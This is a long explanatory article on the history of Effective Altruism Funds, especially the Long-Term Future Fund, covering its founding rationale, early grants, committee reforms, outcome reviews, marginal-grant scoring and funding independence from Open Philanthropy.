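# Effective Altruism Funds: the case for small, early and high-risk grants

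## Why EA Funds was created, and what its first managers did, 2017 to 2018

Effective Altruism Funds (EA Funds) is a charitable programme that pools donations by cause and lets appointed fund managers decide which projects receive the money. It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement, started the programme in 2017 with four funds: global health and development, animal welfare, the long-term future, and the effective altruism community. EA Funds later said it had separated from CEA in 2020. The two began merging again in 2025, according to the reference entry *Effective Altruism Funds* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and CEA now runs the programme. Most of the dispute about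 EA Funds has concerned the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which paid for work to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, in later years mostly risks from AI. EA Funds announced the LTFF's closure in August 2026.

The case for giving through such a programme, instead of straight to a charity, rests on three claims. The first is that people who spend much of their working time studying grants will choose better than most donors can in an evening. The second is that large foundations overlook small, new projects, so a smaller funder can find good work that nobody else is paying for. The third is that funders should practise hits-based giving, which means accepting that most grants will achieve little, because a few very large successes are expected to justify the whole set. Any of these claims could be true without the others. A specialist might conclude that the best grants go to large, well-known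 organisations, and a funder who looks for small projects might be poor at telling the good ones from the bad.

### The argument of February 2017

William MacAskill, then chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), set out the plan in CEA's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017). He argued that a careful donor has to decide which cause matters most, which methods work best within it, and which charities use those methods and still need money. If thousands of donors each did this research, they would mostly duplicate one another's work. MacAskill wanted a few people to do it in depth while everyone else got on with other things.

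Some donors had already found ways to avoid the work. One was to defer to Nick Beckstead, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, the large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Since 2012 Beckstead had run a side project, the EA Giving Group, with an anonymous private donor who supplied most of the money. The other was the donor lottery, in which entrants pay into a pool and one winner decides where all of it goes. Each entrant's chance of winning is proportional to their payment, so $1,000 buys a 1% chance of allocating $100,000. On average, entrants direct as much money as they put in, but only the winner has to do any research. MacAskill presented the funds as a simpler way to meet the same demand, and hoped that donors acting together could become a "people's foundation" with influence like the Gates Foundation's.

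Carl Shulman had set out the theory six weeks earlier in *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin* (2016). Shulman worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and consulted for Open Philanthropy. He argued that donors who care only about the average good their money will do, and do not mind a gamble, should never expect to do worse than a giant foundation. They can give to a charity that the foundation already plans to support and ask the foundation to cut its own grant by the same amount. The foundation then has that much more to spend later, so the small donor has in effect funded its "last dollar", the least valuable spending it will eventually make. Shulman thought Open Philanthropy's last dollar would do more good than a gift to the top charities of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy had grown.

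That sets a floor, and to beat it a donor has to reach a field before the foundation does. Shulman illustrated this with a model in which the benefit of funding a field grows with the logarithm of the total spent on it. The value of one more dollar is then inversely proportional to that total, so it falls by 90% after a tenfold expansion and by 99% after a hundredfold expansion. Early dollars are worth a great deal on this model, but there must be some reason why the large funder has not already supplied them. Shulman offered several. An embarrassing grant does more harm to a foundation with billions still to spend than to a donor with little to lose. A charity with one dominant funder loses some independence. And Open Philanthropy's staff were allocating well over $1,000 for every hour they worked, which left room for a smaller donor to think longer about each grant. Shulman put the best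 scale for a donor somewhere between $100,000 and $100 million.

Shulman's main historical example was Beckstead's giving group, which had backed organisations working on AI risk and on effective altruism years before Open Philanthropy entered either area. The example is suggestive, but Shulman had advised the group, and he cautioned that arriving early does not prove a donor did better than the last dollar. He also quoted Beckstead as saying that, with Open Philanthropy now active in these areas, it had become harder to find opportunities as promising and neglected as before.

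The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) then chose all its first managers from GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, the two institutions that donors were supposed to complement. Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell took global health, Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy took animal welfare, and Beckstead took both the LTFF and what became the EA Community Fund. CEA said that it respected these organisations' judgement of charities more than anyone else's, and that their staff knew which grants Open Philanthropy was planning and so could see where gaps would remain. If the managers found no gaps, donations would merely add to Open Philanthropy's spending in that area. MacAskill called even this worst case "a great outcome".

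By Shulman's argument, the worst case is tolerable because it is the floor. But the choice of managers did much more to secure that floor than to improve the chance of beating it. A separate pot of money might free a program officer from some of the foundation's caution about its reputation, but it does not give the officer more hours. CEA also had to qualify the floor within weeks. In an April progress report, EA Funds (2017) admitted that it had understated the risk, because Open Philanthropy would probably spend its last dollar decades in the future, and a donor who relies on that comparison is trusting the foundation's judgement over all that time.

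### Early objections

Readers questioned the neglect claim before the funds had opened. In the comments on the forum version of the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introducing the EA Funds*, one objected that small donors often act like angel investors, paying for projects they know through friends. The commenter argued that pooling their money would raise the smallest grant worth a manager's time and narrow the range of people whose projects anyone hears about. Kerry Vaughan, who worked on the funds at CEA, replied that donors giving $10,000 or less had rarely paid for new projects, because evaluating one takes too long to be worth it at that scale. Vaughan said the people who did this well had budgets in the hundreds of thousands or low millions, and that a pooled fund would resemble them. Another commenter cited the Local Effective Altruism Network as a counterexample, since it had raised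 $65,000 for its 2016 work entirely from donors giving under $15,000 each.

Vaughan's own experience raised more doubt about the plan than either point. He had run EA Ventures, CEA's earlier scheme to match new projects with donors. It closed because there were fewer good projects and less donor interest than expected, and because CEA's other work had begun to look more valuable. Vaughan came away doubting that many promising new projects needed money, partly because the best ones could often raise it without help. So when CEA launched the funds, it already had some evidence against the idea that small projects were short of money.

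Another criticism concerned delegation. In *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, Ben Hoffman (2017) compared the movement to a three-year-old who fills her good-behaviour chart with stickers she awards herself. Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, thought GiveWell had earned trust by publishing careful predictions of how much good a charity would do, and that nobody had checked whether the predictions came true. One of his examples was VillageReach, which worked on vaccine logistics in Mozambique and received over $2 million on GiveWell's recommendation, at an estimated $1,000 per life saved. GiveWell later came to doubt the evidence from the pilot programme, but told Hoffman that a follow-up study had not been a priority, and still counted the $2 million in its published record of money moved.

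Hoffman pointed out that the amount of money GiveWell moved measured how far people trusted it, not what the money achieved. GiveWell had used that trust to build Open Philanthropy, whose grants were harder to check, and CEA was now asking ordinary donors to let Open Philanthropy's staff distribute their money. An appeal that began with the needs of the very poor now directed donations to a foundation that already had billions. Hoffman liked Beckstead's judgement and did not object to people delegating to him, but he wanted CEA to argue for that openly and to appoint at least one manager from outside, such as the development economist Chris Blattman.

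One commenter replied that GiveWell had earned its credibility rather than borrowed it, because it published its reasoning and let readers judge it. Donors could not learn from this how much good their money would do, but they could see that GiveWell chose better than they would. The same commenter saw little difference between recommending charities and running a fund, because both involve asking donors to defer. Hoffman answered that people can dispute a recommender's claims about a charity, whereas giving to a fund means trusting a person. Vaughan pointed to the fund pages, which listed Beckstead's past grants and writings. Hoffman agreed that those pages were clear but still objected to the marketing that brought newcomers to them. CEA had already conceded part of this complaint when EA Funds acknowledged that the website of Giving What We Can, CEA's pledge scheme for donors, had promoted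 the funds during what was supposed to be a three-month trial, without linking to the arguments for them.

Another commenter doubted that people would learn much from the audits Hoffman wanted, because randomised trials had already shown that bed nets prevent malaria, and later changes in malaria rates have too many other causes to overturn that result. This is a reasonable defence of GiveWell's charities, but it doesn't apply to the LTFF, which had no such trials. The record of its manager, Beckstead, consisted of a list of organisations he had supported early. Trusting his judgement may well have been sensible, but Hoffman was right that nobody had measured how good it was.

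### What Beckstead did with the money

The LTFF's first grant seemed to fit the strategy closely. Andrew Critch, a researcher, wanted $50,000 to start the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which would give administrative and technical help to people studying threats to humanity's survival. Beckstead gave the $14,838.02 that the fund then held and found the rest elsewhere, including from the giving group. In an explanation published by EA Funds in April 2017, he said that the idea made sense, that he knew Critch and believed he could carry it out, and that its usefulness would be clear in a year or two. He had not looked much into whether someone else would have funded it. The EA Community Fund made its first grant, of about $83,000, to EA Sweden, another young organisation, and completed it in January 2018.

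Donors then saw no further grants from the LTFF for more than a year, and none from the community fund for about seven months. Henry Stanley (2018) reported in *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently* on 31 January that the LTFF had $348,167 unspent, 95% of all the money it had ever received, and the community fund had $206,271 unspent, or 71%. CEA told Stanley that managers had wide discretion over timing and tended to make large, infrequent grants.

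Stanley returned to the subject in April with *How to improve EA Funds* (2018). Organisations in the movement had said in a survey that they valued a donation a year away at 12% less than one today, a figure he found surprisingly high. At that rate, delay would cost about $66,000 a year on the January balances of Beckstead's two funds. Stanley also complained that the money was held in cash, though the 1% to 2% he thought government bonds would pay was small by comparison. He was more troubled that CEA published no payout schedule, because without one donors could not decide sensibly between the funds and giving directly. He suggested paying out every three months, and sending money to each area's leading charities by default whenever a manager was too busy to choose.

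The same month, Beckstead said that he was behind schedule, planned to make grants about once a year, and expected most of the money to go to organisations he already knew. He was not reviewing unsolicited proposals for small projects, in which one or two people work for a year or two, because his other responsibilities left him no time to vet them. He worried less about wasting money than about the harm that badly vetted projects could do. They might represent important ideas poorly, or continue after failing and keep better projects from replacing them. He sent people proposing small projects to EA Grants, a separate CEA programme.

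This is a serious argument against making small grants carelessly. It also applies to hits-based giving, because the calculation behind it assumes that a failed grant loses only the money granted. But it also meant that the manager of a fund created to find overlooked projects had stopped looking at the ones that came to him. EA Grants was closed to applicants at the time. A commenter on Stanley's second post called the result a structural bottleneck. The commenter said that Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and EA Grants were all short of staff, that none could easily handle a request for $10,000, and that people without connections to a funder had little chance.

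Evan Gaensbauer, who followed the funds closely but did not donate to them, compiled these complaints in July 2018. He noted that the fund pages discouraged donors who preferred established organisations, because the manager was likely to keep backing new ones, but that Beckstead was now saying nearly the opposite. He asked CEA to appoint more managers and urged people to stop giving to the two funds until something changed.

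Gaensbauer also wrote that the LTFF held over $1 million and the community fund almost $600,000, and he dated Stanley's much lower figures to April. Stanley had taken those lower figures from the website in January and later repeated them. Gaensbauer's figures fit the balances that CEA reported at the end of March, but they were somewhat too high. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Funds* (2018) explained that the March balances included money that had not yet arrived, some of it from people who had only been testing the website. The funds had still grown a great deal, helped by donations of cryptocurrency.

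Beckstead replied that he had just recommended grants that would use all the available money. He said he had made few before because Open Philanthropy could fund most of what he wanted to support, and had far more money to allocate. He regretted that the fund pages said "likely" where "may" would have been more accurate, but thought donors should have understood that he would grant their money at his discretion. He agreed that a manager with more time would be better. Gaensbauer accepted that Beckstead had acted in good faith and blamed CEA for not keeping donors informed.

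The final grants, which Beckstead (2018), in *July 2018*, explained in a single statement for both funds, went to five organisations:

| Recipient | LTFF | EA Community Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (AI safety research) | $488,994 | – |
| Center for Applied Rationality (training in reasoning) | $174,021 | – |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | $162,537 | $56,061 |
| 80,000 Hours (career advice) | $91,450 | $75,818 |
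| Founders Pledge (giving by entrepreneurs) | – | $393,939 |
| Total | $917,002 | $525,818 |

Beckstead set the amounts roughly in proportion to each organisation's number of staff, with extra for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute because donors had favoured the LTFF. He suggested that the recipients use the money to save their employees' time, for instance through better electronics or help with childcare, because their work was otherwise much less short of funds than it had been. He referred readers to Open Philanthropy's published assessments for his opinion of each organisation.

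None of the five organisations was obscure. One anonymous critic complained that a paragraph and four bullet points were too little justification for more than $1 million, and Gaensbauer observed that donors would have thought of these organisations themselves. About 15% of the total went to CEA, where Beckstead was a trustee. CEA had disclosed this conflict of interest from the start. The grants did not entirely duplicate Open Philanthropy's funding, because Beckstead had wanted to make his grants there larger and had been unable to. The grants may have been good, but it is hard to find a neglected project or a risky one among them, and a donor who wanted to support these organisations could have done so a year earlier without a fund manager.

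Bollard's record suggests that employment at Open Philanthropy was not the whole explanation. His first round for the Animal Welfare Fund, which EA Funds described in April 2017, divided $180,000 among nine groups. Open Philanthropy already supplied about half the budget of three of them and was wary of making them more dependent on it, which is the sort of barrier Shulman had described. Hassenfeld, by contrast, sent everything in his fund to the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveWell's existing recommendation, because Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy's grants, was already funding all of GiveWell's more experimental proposals. An insider's ability to find gaps depended on how much the institution left unfunded and whether the insider had time to look.

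### CEA's revision

On 7 August 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) acknowledged several problems with EA Funds. It had expected the fund managers to easily find grants that their own institutions were reluctant to make but that were as good as the ones they made at work. This had "turned out not to be the case in all situations". CEA had also become uneasy that so few viewpoints were behind the movement's funding, and it admitted that it had put EA Funds aside earlier in the year in favour of other projects. It still recommended the funds to donors who wanted to save time. But although it had started from the premise that specialists would choose better than donors deeply involved in the community, it now thought those donors might well do better alone, especially if they knew of an early-stage project through their own contacts.

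Beckstead stepped down. In a statement CEA published, he said that Open Philanthropy's spending in his areas had grown faster than he expected, leaving fewer grants that he could make only through EA Funds. He also said his extra hours were better spent at Open Philanthropy. He thought his successors should be people "who can't make most of their grants through other means".

In October the Centre for Effective Altruism handed both of Beckstead's funds to committees and scheduled three LTFF grant rounds a year. Matt Fallshaw, a technology entrepreneur, chaired the LTFF committee, with Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu as members and Beckstead as one of two advisers. CEA expected a group to spend more time finding and checking projects, to hear of more projects through its members' contacts, and to publish fuller reasons for its grants. It left Hassenfeld in sole charge of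 global health as "something of a control group". One commenter asked what qualified the new LTFF managers to judge research proposals, since none appeared to have a research record in the relevant fields. Fallshaw answered that he had followed the field for over ten years, that he had picked the others for their intelligence, knowledge and connections, and that they would consult experts when they felt they lacked the expertise themselves.

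## Small speculative grants in 2019 and how they turned out

In July 2018 Beckstead divided the LTFF's money among four established organisations. The committee that replaced him invited anyone to apply. It opened its second round early in 2019 for about a month, then reopened it for two weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. Members voted independently and settled the final list by discussion. Habryka, Toner, Wage and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Future Fund*, recommended 23 grants worth $923,150 and gave reasons for each.

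All but one of the 23 grants were for between $10,000 and $70,000, and most were for individuals. Metaculus, a forecasting website, was to get $70,000. Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on how to limit an AI system's side effects, was to get $30,000. Orpheus Lummis was to get $10,000 to study machine learning before starting a doctorate. Another $250,000, or 27% of the total, was for three organisations: $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), $50,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and $50,000 for Ought, a nonprofit trying to put ideas from AI alignment research into practice.

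Habryka recommended the largest grant, to CFAR, because it had cancelled its autumn fundraiser after mishandling a community dispute and might otherwise have had to lay people off. He thought CFAR's introductory workshops had done a lot of good, but its founders had left and he doubted that the remaining staff cared much about those workshops. MIRI had enough money already, so he kept its grant small, but he was not sure that this was right. If a few projects do far more good than the rest because of lasting features such as their staff and choice of problem, a funder should perhaps keep adding money to its best guess. Believing in rare, enormous successes therefore does not by itself favour small or new projects. On the other hand, he was unsure that he could pick out the best projects, and a funder learns more by trying many.

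CEA still had to approve the list. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout page, *April 2019* (2019), lists only 21 grants, worth $875,150. It omits two recommendations worth $48,000 in total. One was $20,000 for Lauren Lee, a former CFAR instructor who wanted to work on preventing burnout. It failed the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and CEA declined a revised version as outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor funded her project instead. The other was $28,000 to give copies of a book to mathematics olympiad contestants, which a private donor paid for before CEA had made a decision.

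One commenter estimated that 20 of the 23 recommendations were for projects that neither individual donors nor large foundations would have found. That is probably too high, since private donors funded both of the recommended projects that CEA did not fund. One grantee, Jacob L., already had money from two other funders and applied only because of logistical trouble with them. The committee may still have helped by bringing projects to donors' attention. It also gave $50,000 to Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow, after another EA Funds committee turned it down.

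Habryka wrote 15 of the 23 explanations and was unusually frank about how much he didn't know. He doubted that Turner's line of research would lead to much, but relied on researchers he trusted who disagreed. He felt least sure of Lummis, and would have talked to that applicant if he'd had a little more time. He recommended $20,000 for Connor Flexman, who lived in the same group house as him, and admitted he had seen no evidence of Flexman's competence that an outsider could check. Alex Zhu gave almost identical reasons for backing three independent researchers, one of whom had founded a company with him. He thought their directions were promising and learned a lot from talking to them. Much of the committee's expertise was knowledge of people. In 2017 a critic of the funds had said that small donors already funded projects they knew through friends. The committee was doing something similar,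 though with an open application form and published reasons.

### The book for olympiad contestants

Readers argued most about the $28,000 grant to Mikhail Yagudin, who wanted to give *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to about 650 contestants at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in St Petersburg. The book is fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, in which Harry investigates magic using scientific methods. It fills four hardcover volumes, and Yagudin budgeted about $43 a set.

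Habryka broke the case into three questions. The first was how the book affects its readers. He had seen that many of the people he most respected in the community, including some of the grantees and committee members, had joined after reading it. He thought it taught scientific reasoning well because readers follow characters as they form and drop hypotheses, and can work out the plot's mysteries for themselves. The second question was whether olympiad contestants were the right readers. He thought so, because they are very able and young enough to change their plans. The third was whether Yagudin's team could do the job, which Habryka called the "weakest link". He did not know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him. He was reassured by the team's coordination with a summer programme for gifted students and with the group that had printed the book in Russian, and by the limited harm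 a failure could do.

The first step is weaker than Habryka allowed, because he could see the people the book had drawn in but not the many readers it hadn't changed. He estimated that it had hundreds of thousands of readers, so even if it drew in many people, its effect per copy could have been tiny. That might still have been enough. If one contestant in 650 had gone on to important research because of the book, the grant would have bought that for $28,000. The evidence against the third step is stronger. Mikhail Samin, who ran the Russian printing, later denied any coordination. In the discussion of *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners who've received HPMOR* (2025), he confirmed that his own distribution of the book, which was mostly crowdfunded, had no connection to the grant.

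The main critic in 2019 objected that Habryka had no evidence that the books would do more than the alternatives. The critic said that books about effective altruism were cheaper and more relevant, that a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer was free, and that olympiad medallists already reasoned well. The critic also thought newcomers would feel misled, because the movement's own introduction recommended EA Funds to people who wanted to give effectively, and such people would expect "evidence and careful analysis".

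Habryka answered that he was not trying to recruit anyone, and that it would be wrong to press schoolchildren to join a movement. The organisers were willing to hand out this book because some of them had read and liked it, so the other books were not really an option. He also thought that the book teaches different skills from those that win olympiads. He said that grantmakers should fund whatever they think is most effective, even if the evidence is hard to communicate, then explain as much as they can and look for counterarguments. As for newcomers, the fund's page already listed a preference for established organisations as the first reason not to donate, and he offered to improve the wording.

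Habryka was right that a rule against hard-to-explain grants would exclude some very good ones. But donors can only tell whether a grantmaker's private reasons are good by checking the results later. The warning was also incomplete, because an organisation's age is not a reliable guide to how risky it is to fund. Another donor, who had begun giving to EA Funds less often, complained that the LTFF never stated its theory of change, or how the work it funded was supposed to improve the long-term future. Donors had to infer one from a list of grants, many of them for obscure AI safety research. The April explanations helped with individual grants, and one commenter found them more informative than a typical GiveWell report, but they did not explain why the fund preferred this mixture of grants to another.

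### The arithmetic of hits

Habryka's defence follows *Hits-based giving*, an essay Open Philanthropy had published three years earlier. In it, Holden Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the foundation would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. Expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by probability. A grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky suspected that the best philanthropy mostly looks like the second grant. He pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crop yields, which is credited with saving over a billion people from starvation, and to Katharine McCormick, who paid for early research on the contraceptive pill.

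An invented example shows how much can depend on one success. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants of equal size. Ninety achieve nothing, nine produce benefits worth twice their cost, and one produces benefits worth 200 times its cost. The benefits add up to 18 + 200 = 218 times the cost of a single grant, so the fund produces $2.18 of benefit for each dollar it spends. Without the best grant, the average falls to about $0.18. For the fund to break even, that grant has to be worth at least 82 times its cost. If the fund manager thought it was worth 200 times its cost but it was really worth 50, the fund would lose money, even if the manager was right about the other 99 grants.

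Karnofsky argued, contrary to ordinary ideas of careful giving, that a funder looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence, defer to experts, expect to justify every grant fully in writing, or go to great lengths to avoid conflicts of interest. He lived with friends from the movement, and a rule against taking their advice would have excluded some of the people whose judgement he valued most. He still wanted staff to disclose such ties and to consult colleagues who had none. Habryka's recommendation of a housemate was acceptable by that standard, since he had disclosed the connection and explained his hesitation.

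The LTFF was an awkward fit for the essay's approach in two other ways. Karnofsky wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, because he thought compromises among people with different views were unlikely to produce extraordinary grants, but CEA had just replaced a single manager with a committee that voted. The LTFF also depended on individual donors, while Karnofsky thought the approach better suited major philanthropists, who have time to study the reasoning that individual donors would often have to take on trust.

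A funder who expects most grants to fail can explain away almost any run of failures, so someone has to count the successes. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016), Peter Wildeford proposed a study to do this for Open Philanthropy and offered $1,500 for carrying it out.

### What became of the grants

The LTFF did not plan a systematic check of how its grants turned out. Habryka said in 2019 that the managers lacked the time, and that he would examine results when grantees applied for more money. That approach would undercount failures because it would miss people who gave up.

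In June 2021, Nuño Sempere, an outsider, made the first public attempt to assess how the grants turned out. His *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) covers 23 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. These are not the same 23 that were recommended in April. He searched Google, the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, for signs of what each grantee had done in the two years or more since the grant. He aimed to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fifth of the time, and mostly did not contact the grantees. He judged each project against its own stated purpose, or against something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

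| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 26% | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 22% | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 13% | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | 26% | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 |

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. Ozzie Gooen, who had suggested the review, was in line for $70,000 in the April round.

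Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, which is 48% by number and about 41% by money. Sempere gave a success rate of "30 to 40%" without showing how he got it. He may have included the five omitted grants in the total, which would give 39% by number and 33% by money. The six grants with little information matter more than this discrepancy, because the rate by number would rise from 48% to 74% if all six had succeeded. Sempere had at first assumed that a lack of information meant failure, but when he followed up on some grants he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

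A $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, was one of those that beat expectations. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income, and thought either figure very cheap. But he said the value of the videos depends on whether they produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he could not measure. In a later forum discussion, one commenter knew of people who traced their decision to work on AI safety to Miles's videos, and a handful of such people could matter more than all the other views.

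Sempere also noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do had done much better than the rest. This is useful to a grantmaker, but it complicates the case for early grants. The safest applicants had first worked for nothing, and a fund that prefers them leaves someone else, often the applicant, to pay for the riskiest stage.

Readers of the review disagreed about what the success rate meant. Sempere found it disappointing at first, then thought it might be about right for a fund seeking hits. One commenter thought the results were so good that the LTFF must have been taking too little risk. Another saw good calibration, because about as many grants had fallen short of expectations as had exceeded them. The table can't rule out any of these readings, because it counts successes without measuring their size. A project that slightly exceeded a modest goal sits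 in the same row as one that changed a field. One commenter pointed out that a single grant could have produced 99% of the total benefit, and Sempere agreed that leaving out total value was one of the review's main weaknesses.

The sample was also too small to test for rare hits. If one grant in 100 is a hit, the chance that 23 grants include none is 0.99^23, or about 79%, so a review of this size would usually find no hits even if the fund's strategy were excellent. Even 100 grants would include no hit 37% of the time, and a reviewer would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A commenter on Sempere's review suggested Roam Research, a note-taking company, as a possible hit, but the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) lists the grant to Roam in the round just after the sample.

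The executive director of EA Funds welcomed the review and suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that forum users rated highly. Three years later, few evaluations had been published. In *Review of past grants* (2024), the forum user Nicolae looked up a $100,000 LTFF grant made in July 2022 to Lone Pine Games. The grant was for making and marketing a video game about the stop-button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. After almost two years, Nicolae could find no trace of the game, and wrote that many other grants were worse.

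The grant's main evaluator agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and said he probably would not make it again. He had approved it when the movement had more money than it could easily spend, partly from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He also said that most early entrepreneurial projects produce nothing, and told donors who wanted GiveWell's standard of analysis not to give to the LTFF. EA Funds said that grantees sent progress reports every six months, but that it had not made Lone Pine's payments conditional on progress. EA Funds believed that the company had put in the promised hours, and was reluctant to reclaim money without having agreed in advance what counted as satisfactory progress.

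This one failure is weak evidence against the strategy, because funders who make high-risk grants expect many to fail, and Nicolae had picked it out for criticism. The missing records are more concerning. In 2022, one commenter found that EA Funds had received roughly $50 million and made hundreds of grants without publishing an assessment of the results. The evaluator regretted this too, and said that better public reviews would be among his first priorities if he had more time.

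Even a finished game might have been hard to judge. Commenters compared the project with a successful game about an AI that makes paperclips, which had reached 450,000 players in 11 days. One commenter knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of the paperclip game. The grant's evaluator knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through it, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000.

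Another commenter suggested spending 2% of the fund's money on outside evaluation. For a fund granting $1 million a year, that would provide $60,000 to review three years of grants, or about 75 grants at the April 2019 average of about $40,000 each. If only one grant in 100 is a hit, there is a 47% chance that a review of 75 grants would find none.

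## What an extra donation bought when money was short, 2023 to 2025

A fund that ranks its applications and pays for the best ones first will spend an extra donation on the best application it would otherwise have turned down. This marginal grant may be worth much less than the fund's successes or its average grant. Donors tend to picture those when they give, but other people have already paid for them.

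How much less an extra dollar buys than the average one depends on how well the managers can rank grants. Suppose again that one grant in 100 produces nearly all of a fund's benefit. If managers can recognise it in advance, they will fund it first, and a late donor's money will go to one of the other 99. If nobody can recognise it, the last grant approved is as likely to be the hit as the first. Two of the arguments for EA Funds therefore conflict, because the better the specialists are at choosing, the less an extra dollar buys compared with the average one.

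This began to matter in practice after FTX collapsed in November 2022. Donations to the LTFF fell, partly because cryptocurrencies and technology shares had done badly, while applications increased and, in the managers' opinion, improved.

### Scores and thresholds

Between March 2022 and March 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, or $34,600 on average. These figures come from the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), which Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, and Linch Zhang, a part-time LTFF manager, wrote to show donors what more money would buy.

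One manager took the lead on each application, weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the application if the average passed a threshold. That threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and was 2.9 by August.

A plain average favours projects that nobody dislikes. Scores of 5, 1 and 1 average 2.3, which falls below a threshold of 2.5, while three scores of 3 pass even a threshold of 2.9. Karnofsky had warned against this sort of compromise. According to *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), the managers tried to correct for this by favouring projects that one of them found very exciting and the others were neutral about. They gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people entering AI safety, although two of the three managers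 who had studied the application closely doubted that it was good enough.

To find the marginal grant, Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their costs from the top. He and Zhang then drew applications at random from each band of the ranking, and Zhang combined them into fictional ones. With only $100,000 to spend over six months, the fund might pay $55,000 for a highly recommended computer scientist with a new doctorate to spend a year looking for ways advanced AI models fail. With $5 million, it might also pay $15,000 to translate a blog series about AI into Spanish. With $10 million, it might also give a doctoral student $2,000 to present a paper at a prestigious conference, even though the managers did not think the research mattered much. The threshold score was 2.5 for a $5 million budget and 2.0 for $7.5 million, while $10 million would have required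 a lower threshold than the fund had ever used. The fund's reserves and firm promises came to about $1 million.

Parikh and Zhang warned that the scores were precise only near the threshold, because managers were mostly judging whether an application would clear it. The short descriptions also left out most of what the managers knew about applicants, which mattered a lot in real decisions. In replies to the post, one manager said that zero in principle meant no better than burning the money, but admitted giving low positive scores to grants that seemed slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote that manager. Another gave such grants negative scores and offered to withdraw them if others felt strongly. A score of 2.9 therefore does not mean 45% more benefit than a score of 2.0. The tiers show the order in which the fund would have spent its money, but not how steeply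 the value fell from one tier to the next, which a donor needs to know to compare the LTFF with another charity.

The higher threshold made applicants much less likely to get a grant. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) put the acceptance rate at 37.4% for January 2022 to April 2023. Over the next 11 months it was 19.3%, and the fund paid out $5.4 million in 141 grants. The threshold peaked around September 2023, then fell back to about its early 2023 level as donations arrived. Some projects that the fund narrowly rejected in the autumn would have met the threshold by the spring.

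Giving What We Can recommended the LTFF in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), partly because the fund had good applicants and room for more money. It criticised the fund's managers for writing down too little of their reasoning and answering applicants too slowly. Asya Bergal, who stepped down as LTFF chair in 2023, agreed in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the fund had failed to stay fast and reliable as applications multiplied. The evaluation has some value because it was close to an outside check, but it took only about ten researcher-days, and Giving What We Can and EA Funds belonged to the same legal entity at the time.

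### Independence from Open Philanthropy

A fund meant to find what Open Philanthropy misses should not depend on it. But in 2022 the foundation supplied 40% of the LTFF's money and 84% of the money for the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), the successor to the EA Community Fund. Both funds' chairs worked for the foundation, as Beckstead had.

In August 2023, Zhang and Parikh announced that the LTFF's chair would step down, as the EAIF's already had, and asked the public for about $2.7 million for the LTFF and $1.7 million for the EAIF over six months (Linch 2023). They wanted to support some views that other grantmakers did not share, and to let small projects disagree with Open Philanthropy without fearing for their funding. Open Philanthropy wanted fewer entanglements, partly to protect its reputation. Under the old arrangement, it could respond to each dollar the public donated by giving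 the funds a dollar less and spending it on something else. Shulman had recommended that kind of substitution in 2016 as a safe minimum, but it does not help a donor who wants to support a judgement different from Open Philanthropy's.

Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a temporary match. For six months, it would add $2 for every $1 other donors gave, up to $3.5 million per fund.

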